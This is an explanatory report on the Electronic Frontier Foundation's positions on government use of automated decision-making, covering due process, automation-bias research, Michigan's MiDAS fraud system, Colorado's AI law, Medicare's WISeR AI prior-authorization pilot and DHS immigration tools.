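# The Electronic Frontier Foundation on automated decision-making in government and public benefits

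## What does the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to when governments decide by algorithm?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco nonprofit that has worked on civil liberties in digital technology since 1990. It sues public agencies, often under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal records and sue if the agency does not produce them. It also comments on proposed agency rules, signs coalition letters and lobbies legislatures. EFF's list of its work on algorithms includes a suit for records about WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which private companies use AI to review treatment requests. The list also includes a letter with about 140 other groups opposing AI in immigration decisions, and comments opposing a federal housing rule that would have shielded landlords, banks and insurers from discrimination suits when they rely on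 algorithmic models.

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of rules, statistics or AI to make a decision about a person, or to recommend one to an official. The term is deliberately broad. *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024), a report written for EFF, includes every algorithm that a computer runs as part of a decision, with or without machine learning, so even a twenty-line eligibility formula counts.

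Some of these systems make the decision themselves, as when software compares two databases, finds a mismatch and stops a payment before any official looks at the case. Others only make recommendations, such as giving a judge a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. EFF holds both kinds of system to the same standard. It does not think an agency using the second kind can answer objections just by saying that a human decided.

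### The standard

EFF holds that government use of automated decision-making must meet "a very high bar", and that systems supporting consequential decisions must be "interpretable, explainable and auditable". It also calls for meaningful transparency, due process for the people affected, and impact assessments that examine a system's likely errors, bias and other harms before and during its use.

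The adjectives overlap in ordinary speech, but each rules out a different failure. A system is interpretable when a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output. A points table for home care that assigns a set number of points for needing help to bathe or dress is easily interpretable, but a neural network with millions of weights is not, even to the people who trained it.

A system is explainable if the agency can give the reason for a particular result in words the person affected understands. For example, a claimant who is told "We cut your care by eight hours because the nurse recorded that you can now dress yourself" can dispute that reason. Even a simple points table would fail this test if it were secret.

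A system is auditable only if independent outsiders can test it, and for that they need the software itself, not just its documentation. EFF cites a DNA analysis program at New York City's medical examiner's office. The program had a bug that could have implicated innocent people, which was discovered only after a court let a defence team analyse the code.

These objections do not amount to a call for a ban. In a nearly identical statement, EFF grants that such systems "can be useful", but adds that many of the most popular AI architectures in use today do not meet its goals.

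### What a government would have to do

EFF sets out its standard most fully in its 2024 report on Latin America. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara base it on the American Convention on Human Rights and the Protocol of San Salvador, which most Latin American states have joined, and on the decisions of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Under these treaties, states must guarantee rights that people can demand. EFF concludes that the authorities must show that an automated decision was not arbitrary, so the person affected does not have to show that it was. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so the report's practical steps apply to U.S. agencies better than its legal argument does.

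The steps begin before anyone buys software. The agency names the problem it wants to solve and checks whether the available data could support a reliable answer. If not, it stops. Otherwise, it applies the test that human-rights law sets for any limit on a right: a law must authorise the plan, the goal must be legitimate, and the means must be adequate, necessary and proportionate. The means are necessary only if there is no less harmful way to reach the goal, so an agency that could clear its backlog by hiring caseworkers would have trouble passing the test. EFF does not accept cost-cutting as the sole purpose. EFF also wants states to reject facial recognition and predictive policing outright.

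Under the framework, the agency carries out this analysis as a human rights impact assessment, with outside experts and the groups the system would affect. A consultation does not count if officials shape it to justify a choice they have already made. Outside data scientists get the source code and anonymised training and test data. Vendors may object that the code is a trade secret, but EFF argues that a company's material interests must not block people's ability to understand a decision about their rights. It wants states' contracts to require vendors to disclose the system's specifications.

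The agency then runs a small pilot, with a published baseline for comparison. Officials who will use the tool get basic training in statistics and in the tool's known shortcomings. Once the system is running, people are told that an algorithm is involved in their case, and the agency must explain how it designed and checked the system and the reasoning behind their own result. They can appeal quickly to a human within the agency, and after that to a court. An independent body with its own budget oversees the whole process. The impact assessment is repeated, and each round ends with the question of whether the state should keep the system at all.

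EFF names Sisbén as one of the systems that prompted the report. Sisbén classifies Colombians by poverty and vulnerability, and they must be classified to access social protection programmes. Its current version sorts households into four lettered groups, from extreme poverty to not poor. Under the framework, a family that lost a subsidy after moving up a group could demand to know which facts caused the change, correct any that were wrong, and have a person review the decision.

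This checklist is thorough but a little impractical. EFF does not rank its demands, and it leaves metrics and thresholds to each assessment, so an agency cannot learn from the framework how accurate a system must be. EFF is firm, though, that technologies with "random or unexplainable rationales" are inappropriate for decisions that affect human rights. Read literally, that would exclude a large language model whose answer varies from one run to the next.

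### The due-process argument

In the United States the same demands rest on the Constitution. Due process is the duty of government to give notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest before it takes away liberty or a benefit. The route from that duty to EFF's standard has four steps:

1. Before the state takes away a benefit or a liberty, it owes the person notice, reasons and some kind of hearing.
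2. A system that nobody can inspect or explain cannot supply the reasons.
3. Human review, the rule that an official must confirm what a system recommends, does not cure this, because the recommendation sways the official.
4. So the state may not rest such decisions on opaque systems, even with an official at the end.

The classic statement of the duty to give notice, reasons and a hearing is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a suit by New York welfare recipients whose payments the city had stopped. The Supreme Court held that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped payments. Recipients had to get timely notice with reasons, and a chance to present evidence and confront adverse witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide using only the evidence from the hearing, and state the grounds for the decision.

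Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court drew back and allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. It told judges to decide how much process a person is due by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrongful deprivation under the existing procedure and the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Since *Mathews*, the amount of process due has been a matter of degree, and EFF's three adjectives cannot be derived directly from the Constitution.

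An opaque system can leave people without reasons for a decision either because the vendor won't explain it or because nobody can. Houston's school district had the first problem when it rated its teachers with a company's secret scoring formula. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their own scores were right. A contract or a court order can fix that kind of opacity by requiring the vendor to disclose how the system works. The problem is harder to fix when nobody can explain the output, because no disclosure would help.

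### Does a human reviewer cure it?

Agencies contest this step most, and experiments can test it. Psychologists call the tendency to over-trust a machine's output automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a good but imperfect computer aid that flagged events. On events the aid missed, students without it responded correctly 97% of the time, and students who had it 59%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges in plain view contradicted it.

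Wrong automated advice can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. These gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. A more cautious estimate comes from a 2012 review of 74 studies by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, who pooled the comparable results from health care and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with working without the aid.

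*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. The last tested 1,345 civil servants, a closer match for the officials who decide benefit claims than students or radiologists are. Participants saw the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not defer more to the algorithm. This weakens the claim that officials are especially deferential to machines. It weakens the due-process argument less, since that argument depends only on the reviewer failing to reach an independent view, whoever gave the advice.

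The step in the list therefore holds only in a weaker form. Review catches some errors and misses many, and how many depends on the reviewer's skill, time and evidence. EFF seems to accept this weaker form, since in its framework it demands human review alongside explanation and tells agencies to plan for automation bias. Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 paper that examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He proposed that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the tool.

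### Michigan's fraud detector

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) illustrates every step of the argument, though it was not an EFF case. The state's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits while earning wages. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage reports, spreading each worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would average the pay to $500 a week over all thirteen weeks. The claimant would then appear to have earned wages in every week on benefits.

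The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. It asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud by default. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by seizing wages and tax refunds. The notice often did not reach the claimant, and it did not explain how the agency had arrived at the accusation.

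More than 40,000 people faced false accusations before the state stopped the automatic findings in 2015. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, Robert Charette reported a later, broader count: 85% of 40,195 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. This isn't a controlled comparison, since people may have handled different cases from those the software decided alone, but the 44% error rate suggests that human involvement was not a reliable safeguard.

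A federal appeals court let the due-process claim against agency officials proceed in 2019. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court held that claimants could seek damages from the state under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. MiDAS was simpler than a neural network, and an audit would have quickly found its worst features, a crude averaging rule and a default against people who did not respond. The case is therefore weak evidence that complex AI inherently violates due process, but much better evidence for requiring notice, testing and appeal.

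### Are officials any more transparent?

Caseworkers have hidden reasons too. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that human decision-makers are harder to examine than algorithms, because an investigator with access to an algorithm can change one input, run it again and compare the results. They are right about motives, but due process has never required knowing what an official was thinking. It requires a decision that cites rules and evidence, which the claimant can challenge and a court can check. An algorithm could allow more scrutiny than that if agencies let outsiders run it, and EFF is fighting for that access.

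In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that machine learning could fit within existing administrative law, including due process. If caseworkers wrongly cut off eight claimants in a hundred, and a model wrongly cuts off four and costs the government less, the model seems to do better under the *Mathews* test, since the private interest is the same either way. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they added that the law requires adequate reasons, not exhaustive ones, and that an agency can often meet this requirement by explaining what it built the model to do and how it validated it.

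But *Mathews* also tells judges to weigh the probable value of additional safeguards, not just the error rate. If an explanation and an appeal would correct two of the model's four errors at little expense, the test favours using the model with those safeguards. The model's accuracy is a reason to use it, but not to withhold the grounds for a decision from the person it has got wrong. Eldridge lost partly because the procedure already gave recipients the agency's reasons, access to their file and a chance to respond in writing before payment stopped.

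When an opaque model is clearly more accurate than any explainable one, EFF's standard would leave some claimants with wrong decisions that the opaque model would have gotten right. EFF defends its standard on the principle that the state must be able to show it was not arbitrary, whereas Coglianese and Lehr offer a calculation. The framework cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that simple models often do as well as black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Where she is right, there is no need to choose between accuracy and explainability. Her argument is stronger for tabular data such as wages and ages than for free text or medical images.

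### What EFF asks of lawmakers

In November 2025 EFF praised Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and asked the state to strengthen it. The act covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, health care and government services. It gave people reasons for decisions, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal with human review, and it required yearly impact assessments. EFF mainly wanted two changes. It wanted people to be able to sue over violations themselves, because no regulator has the resources to pursue every breach. It also wanted the state to delete a presumption that companies which complied with the act had taken reasonable care against discrimination, because that could make discrimination harder to prove.

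Colorado mostly did the opposite. The state had already postponed its AI act to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and the state attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, as News From The States reported. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act before it took effect. The replacement dropped the impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the duty of care against discrimination, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The new duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

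Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) falls well short of what EFF requested in 2025. The one success is that compliance with the new law is no defence to other claims, so the presumption is gone, though only because the duty it softened was removed too. The law creates no new private right of action, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give violators sixty days to fix a curable breach. To enforce the whole act, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and four tenths of a full-time post, which supports EFF's point about regulators' resources.

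Under the act, a human reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output", which should counter automation bias. But people get this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act also exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a system like MiDAS might be exempt in Colorado. And although the act covers decisions on public benefits, it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which leaves it unclear whether a state agency counts.

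The implementing rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The draft kept the January date. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated that date as the deadline.

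EFF also asks Congress to leave such laws in place. In May 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, while noting that it supports some state bills and opposes others. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. EFF later wrote to lawmakers opposing a federal override of state AI laws, whether through the annual defence bill, a standalone bill or an executive order. Congress left the override out of the defence bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) criticises the order as a move towards a regulatory vacuum.

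Congress has since returned to the idea twice, in a bipartisan House draft in June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and a Senate draft in September that would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Supporters of the House draft say states could still regulate how organisations deploy AI and would lose only the power to regulate how companies develop it. On that reading, a law about benefits decisions should survive. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition statement whose listed signers do not include EFF, argues in response that companies can recast almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about its development. It adds that the prospect of years in court would deter a state attorney general with a small budget from bringing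 a case at all.

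## What did EFF's lawsuit reveal about AI review of Medicare treatment?

State AI laws generally do not bind federal agencies, so they offer little help to someone whose treatment depends on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In original Medicare, the government pays for each service, and doctors have rarely needed permission before treating a patient. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which people can choose instead, routinely require prior authorization, which means the provider seeks approval before treatment to be sure the insurer will pay.

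The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, is now testing whether private companies using AI can handle prior authorization in original Medicare too. Its pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in six states on 1 January 2026 and should run until the end of 2031. It started with 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. One company covers each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington, Cohere Health in Texas and Humata Health in Oklahoma.

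### From request to appeal

CMS explains the process to the companies in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026):

1. The provider sends a request with the patient's medical records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims.
2. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
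3. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it, and the approval lasts 120 days.
4. If the request seems to fail the rules, a clinician must review it before the company can deny it. The company then owes the provider a detailed explanation.
5. After a denial, the provider can resubmit the request as often as it likes, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition.
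6. To appeal formally, the provider must treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and wait for it to refuse the claim. The provider or the patient can then use Medicare's ordinary appeals process.

CMS describes prior authorization under WISeR as optional. A provider can skip it, treat the patient and bill Medicare, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the provider risks not being paid. An appeal requires taking the same risk, because if a surgeon will not operate without approval, there is no claim and the patient has nothing to appeal. That patient's fair chance to contest the decision, which due process promises, then depends on whether the surgeon is willing to resubmit the request.

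### Why CMS wanted it

Original Medicare pays for each service, so providers earn more by doing more, whether or not the patient benefits. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cited estimates that 25% of US health spending is waste, and that original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Low-value care has little or no clinical benefit, or carries risks that outweigh its benefit. Cutting it can protect patients as well as save money, since an unnecessary implant exposes someone to pain, bleeding and infection.

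CMS also had some evidence that prior authorization works. Original Medicare already required it for a short list of outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Between late 2019 and late 2023, half-yearly spending on five of them fell from $51 million to $35 million. When Medicare tried prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no harm to patients as measured by emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. The evidence for adding AI was weaker, and CMS itself called it "nascent".

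The savings may also be smaller than the talk of waste suggests. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, predicts a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on WISeR services, and that spending has grown largely because prices rose. Prior authorization can prevent unnecessary treatments but doesn't directly affect prices.

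### EFF asks for the records

EFF sent CMS its FOIA request on 29 January 2026, four weeks after the launch. EFF asked for the contracts with the six companies, the applications that companies had submitted, the payment method, training manuals and any audits. It also asked for tests of the companies' technology for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system makes up).

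CMS had ten days to decide whether to expedite EFF's FOIA request and twenty working days to answer it. It acknowledged the request on 14 February but released no records. On 24 March its FOIA website still listed the projected response date as "Undetermined", and EFF sued in federal court in San Francisco the next day.

EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) argued that WISeR's AI appeared to be denying care at disproportionately high rates. It cited Texas, where officials reported an initial approval rate of 62%, which rose to 84% after human review. The rate in Medicare Advantage is above 92%.

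The comparison with Medicare Advantage is loose because CMS picked WISeR's services for review on the belief that providers often misuse them. Even a flawless reviewer would probably approve fewer of these requests than a plan that reviews all kinds of care. The jump from 62% to 84% is more troubling, because it suggests that more than half of the requests that failed at first later passed. But CMS requires a clinician to review every request before a denial, and it is unclear which stage the 62% describes. The other 38% could be requests that the software had not yet approved, or denials, some of which providers later reversed by sending more paperwork. The increase would be evidence of humans correcting the AI only in the first case.

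### What the September records contained

On 8 September EFF published about 1,000 pages of records obtained through its lawsuit. Cohen (2026) summarised them for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. According to internal status reports from the first few months, companies missed the 72-hour target on a significant number of requests, and one request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

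By 30 March, two companies alone had denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, had denied more than it had approved. These are high numbers for three months, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. To find that out, someone independent would have to check a sample of the denied cases against Medicare's coverage rules.

About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS that its software would not be fully functional and had not been fully tested. It blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time to test the system with providers. CMS would not delay the launch, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". Several months into the pilot, the company still had not finished developing or testing some features.

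Ohio's providers nevertheless complained bitterly in a feedback survey that March. One described patients calling the office "crying in pain" while they waited for approvals or guidance. Another had watched three patients cry at the bedside as they waited to hear about kyphoplasty, a procedure to repair a fractured vertebra. The survey was voluntary, so it cannot show how common such suffering was, but clinicians did report firsthand that waiting hurt patients.

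Delays could do more harm if CMS expands the pilot. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS tells patients that WISeR excludes emergency services and any service that would pose a substantial risk if delayed. But its internal planning document from June 2025 raised the possibility of adding more urgent services in later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. A three-week backlog for these services could be even more harmful than one for a knee procedure.

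### CMS's letters to the companies

On 27 October EFF released more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduced. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, gives the details:

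| Company and state | CMS's letter | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | The online portal, due on 5 January, had also missed an extended deadline of 5 February |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | The company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients |
| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of denials raised questions |

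CMS ordered Innovaccer to produce a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold its pay. It also demanded a plan from Virtix, which had missed turnaround times, according to the newsletter article *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, which draws on reporting by the Seattle station KUOW.

Genzeon replied that it took "full responsibility" and had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter said that it had joined about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that it had been meeting the deadlines since 28 February. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

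The letters reflect both well and badly on CMS. The agency noticed the failures within weeks, set deadlines and threatened penalties. But it had also chosen the launch date, and at least one company had warned it beforehand.

### What a denial is worth

CMS pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, so they have no direct financial reason to prefer a denial. WISeR companies earn a fee only when they deny. For each qualifying denial of a prior authorization request, CMS calculates the fee like this:

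Fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is roughly Medicare's average spending in that area when a patient receives the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for that service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, since the company cannot take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier depends on the company's score for matters such as accuracy and timeliness. It is 100% for a score of at least 85, 95% for 60 to 84, and 90% for anything lower.

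Suppose a procedure has a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%. The discount leaves $3,600, and a company with a good quality score earns a quarter of that, $900, for denying the request. A middling score cuts the fee to $855, and the worst possible score cuts it to $810. The company earns nothing if it approves the request.

The 25% rate is higher than the share of up to 20% that EFF gave in its complaint, citing a news report. However, EFF was right to call attention to the size of the quality penalty once it had the records. The 5–10% reduction applies to the company's own fee, so in this example the worst score costs it $90 on a procedure worth $4,000. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom could recover its lost income by making about 11% more denials that are not overturned.

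CMS argues that other rules discourage wrongful denials, and some do so more strongly than the quality score. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a company earns nothing for a denial that a provider overturns by resubmission or appeal, and may have to return a fee it has already received. The company also pays to review every resubmission, and can collect only one fee per patient for a given service. CMS audits decisions, and can withhold payment or expel a company that performs badly.

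These rules work well when providers fight a company's denials, but they do much less when a provider gives up, because the company keeps the $900 unless an audit catches the error and CMS acts on it. CMS also treats a request that arrives more than 120 days after the first decision as a new one, so a company that wrongly denied the first request seems to keep its fee even if it approves the second.

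As EFF says, the formula gives companies a financial reason to deny treatment, but this does not show that any company acted on it. Comparing payment data with audited decisions might settle whether any did, particularly if errors were more common for services with higher fees.

### How much of this was the AI?

Much of the trouble in the records looks like ordinary administrative failure. In New Jersey and Arizona, CMS complained about letters that had not gone out. In Ohio, the company had planned to approve everything. If it did, AI denials cannot explain the waits there. One Ohio provider had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which Medicare's claims system generates and providers need for billing. Any rushed system with missing portals could have caused such delays, even if humans had made every decision.

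The concerns about Virtix are closer to EFF's objection because they involve the denials themselves. CMS questioned patterns but did not find that the software had caused them. The letters also do not show how individual patients fared. An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, which was not part of EFF's suit, is the best public evidence on that. The hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to finish in about two. Hospitals have an interest in easier payment, and the sample is small, but the reported change is large.

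CMS's main answer on AI is that technology alone can never deny care. It wants software to approve requests automatically where possible, and a clinician to confirm every denial. This is sensible, since a wrong approval costs Medicare money but a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. EFF replies that AI recommendations often influence the humans who review them, which fits the research on automation bias. WISeR has a further problem because the reviewing clinicians work for the companies, as CMS acknowledges in its fact sheet for providers. Both the software's recommendation and the employer's financial interest could push a clinician under time pressure towards denial.

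It would be easier to judge whether clinicians resist that pressure if we knew how often they overrule the software, how long they spend on each case, and whether they see the recommendation before forming their own view. EFF's inventory of the released records includes contracts, status reports, a guide to audits and the applications of 66 companies, but no results from tests of accuracy or bias. CMS was still producing records in September, so those results may still emerge. The records so far are strong evidence that CMS launched WISeR too early, but much weaker evidence that its AI makes bad decisions. They also don't give the public enough information to check CMS's assurance that the AI decides well.

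### The fight in Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave WISeR's critics in Congress some help. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both chambers and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to strike it down. CMS announced WISeR in a public notice in July 2025 without sending it to either chamber or GAO. CMS's parent department argued that the notice was only guidance.

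GAO rejected that argument on 12 May 2026, concluding in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it. CMS had stressed that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged, but GAO accepted that a change of procedure can still substantially affect patients and providers if it could alter the outcome of their claims. This is close to EFF's point that a patient's rights depend on who applies the rules and how, as well as on the rules themselves.

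The decision did not stop the pilot. On 16 July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up Democratic senator Ron Wyden's repeal resolution (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Opposition had been less partisan in the House, where the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill in June that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in original Medicare. Olsen describes this as another sign of lawmakers' concern in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026). The bill then stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running.

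That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill. If they fail, they may have a better chance after 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. As of early December, the companies are still reviewing requests in all six states.

In *Medicare's AI Experiment*, the 11 November issue of EFF's newsletter, Hongo (2026) contrasts treatment decisions by doctors with decisions by a tech company's algorithm. This contrast is a little too simple, since Medicare has always refused to pay for some treatments that doctors recommend. Cohen and Guariglia call more broadly for "stronger legal limits" on government use of automated decision-making. The House funding ban would only partly meet that demand. It would end WISeR and keep similar programmes out of original Medicare, but other agencies could still buy systems that have not been independently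 tested.

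## Why does EFF want AI kept out of immigration decisions?

A ban on AI review in Medicare would not affect the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement and decides many immigration applications. Within DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screens people at the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for citizenship, asylum and other benefits. A mistake by any of these agencies can take away someone's freedom or send them back to a country where they face persecution.

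### Early fights over scoring and screening

In November 2006 DHS disclosed that its Automated Targeting System rated the risk posed by people entering and leaving the country, then admitted that the system had been running for years. HeraldNet's *Air travelers being rated for safety risks* (2006) reported that computers assessed where travellers came from, how they had paid for their tickets, and which seats and meals they chose. Travellers could not see or directly challenge their ratings, which DHS planned to keep for 40 years. EFF sued under FOIA that December. According to its *Millions of U.S. Travelers Affected by Giant Data-Mining Program* (2006), it wanted records on how people could correct errors and how a bad rating might affect them.

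DHS released more than 2,000 pages, many of them heavily redacted. It denied giving passengers numerical scores, but Dines (2009), who summarised the records for EFF, found a 2005 letter that mentioned "risk-scored passenger information". DHS also cut the retention period to 15 years and let travellers ask it to correct wrong data, such as a misspelt name. But it never published the rules that turned the data into a rating, so travellers could not argue, for example, that a one-way ticket is poor evidence of terrorism.

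In July 2017 ICE asked technology companies to help it automate the review of immigrants' social media and other information. It wanted to estimate how likely an applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society", and to assess whether the person intended to commit crimes or terrorism. EFF (2017) joined more than 50 other groups in opposing this "Extreme Vetting Initiative". EFF argued that software handled tone and foreign languages poorly, and that the phrase about contributing to society had no meaning in American law. Language models now handle both tone and foreign languages much better, so the first objection is weaker. The second still holds, because someone would have to invent a definition before software could apply it.

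ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement in May 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) reported. It then turned the project into a $113 million labour contract, which went to General Dynamics, according to Sharma (2019). This was only a partial win for EFF, which had also asked DHS to stop storing immigrants' social media.

### The 2024 letter

In September 2024 EFF, the immigrant-rights group Just Futures Law and 140 other groups wrote to Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security. Their letter, *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication*, drew on research by Just Futures Law and Mijente, another immigrant-rights group, which Mao, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Deportation*, had published that June. The groups objected to these tools:

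| Tool | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to Naturalize | USCIS | Helps decide whether an applicant is eligible for citizenship |
| Asylum Text Analytics | USCIS | Flags asylum applications as possible fraud |
| A planned threat classifier | USCIS | Would label applicants as fraud, public safety or national security threats |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | Estimates how likely a monitored immigrant is to abscond |
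| Risk Classification Assessment | ICE | Recommends whether to detain someone |
| Surveillance towers and sensors | CBP | Detect and track people near the border |

The groups argued that DHS appeared to be violating several federal policies. Congress had told DHS in 2022 to adopt policies on AI and civil rights, and DHS had promised in 2023 not to use AI for improper profiling or large-scale surveillance. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and in March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued binding instructions for AI that affects people's rights. Agencies had to complete impact assessments, consult affected communities and monitor for discrimination. They also had to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, provide a way to fix errors, and let people opt out in favour of a human. Agencies had to stop using any tool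 that did not comply by 1 December 2024, unless the tool was exempt or they obtained an extension or waiver.

The accusation was partly premature, because in September DHS still had more than two months to meet OMB's main requirements. But DHS was already required to publish an inventory of its AI tools, and Mao and colleagues found that it had left out both of ICE's. The groups also had reason to doubt the deadline, since DHS's own chief AI officer could grant waivers.

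EFF's demand was stronger than the coalition's. The coalition asked DHS to cancel or suspend tools that did not comply with the rules, so DHS could keep those that did. In its post about the letter, EFF wrote that DHS "must stop using" AI tools in the immigration system. However, the post ended by calling for a prohibition until DHS had adequately addressed the groups' concerns, which sounds more like a moratorium than a permanent ban. EFF also said that an algorithm should never have the final say on whether someone deserves a safe haven, which leaves some room for algorithms that only advise.

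### How the Hurricane Score worked

ICE lets some people live at home under electronic monitoring while their immigration cases are pending. Nearly 200,000 people were in this programme in late 2024. Some wore GPS trackers, and others used a phone app that checked their face and location. DHS's *Hurricane Score*, an entry in the department's 2025 AI inventory, describes how ICE scored them:

1. ICE built a statistical model from closed cases in the programme, looking for patterns associated with absconding.
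2. When ICE reviewed someone's monitoring, an officer or analyst entered what it already knew about the person.
3. The model returned a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a higher estimated risk of absconding.
4. The officer considered the score alongside other information, and then kept, tightened or loosened the monitoring.

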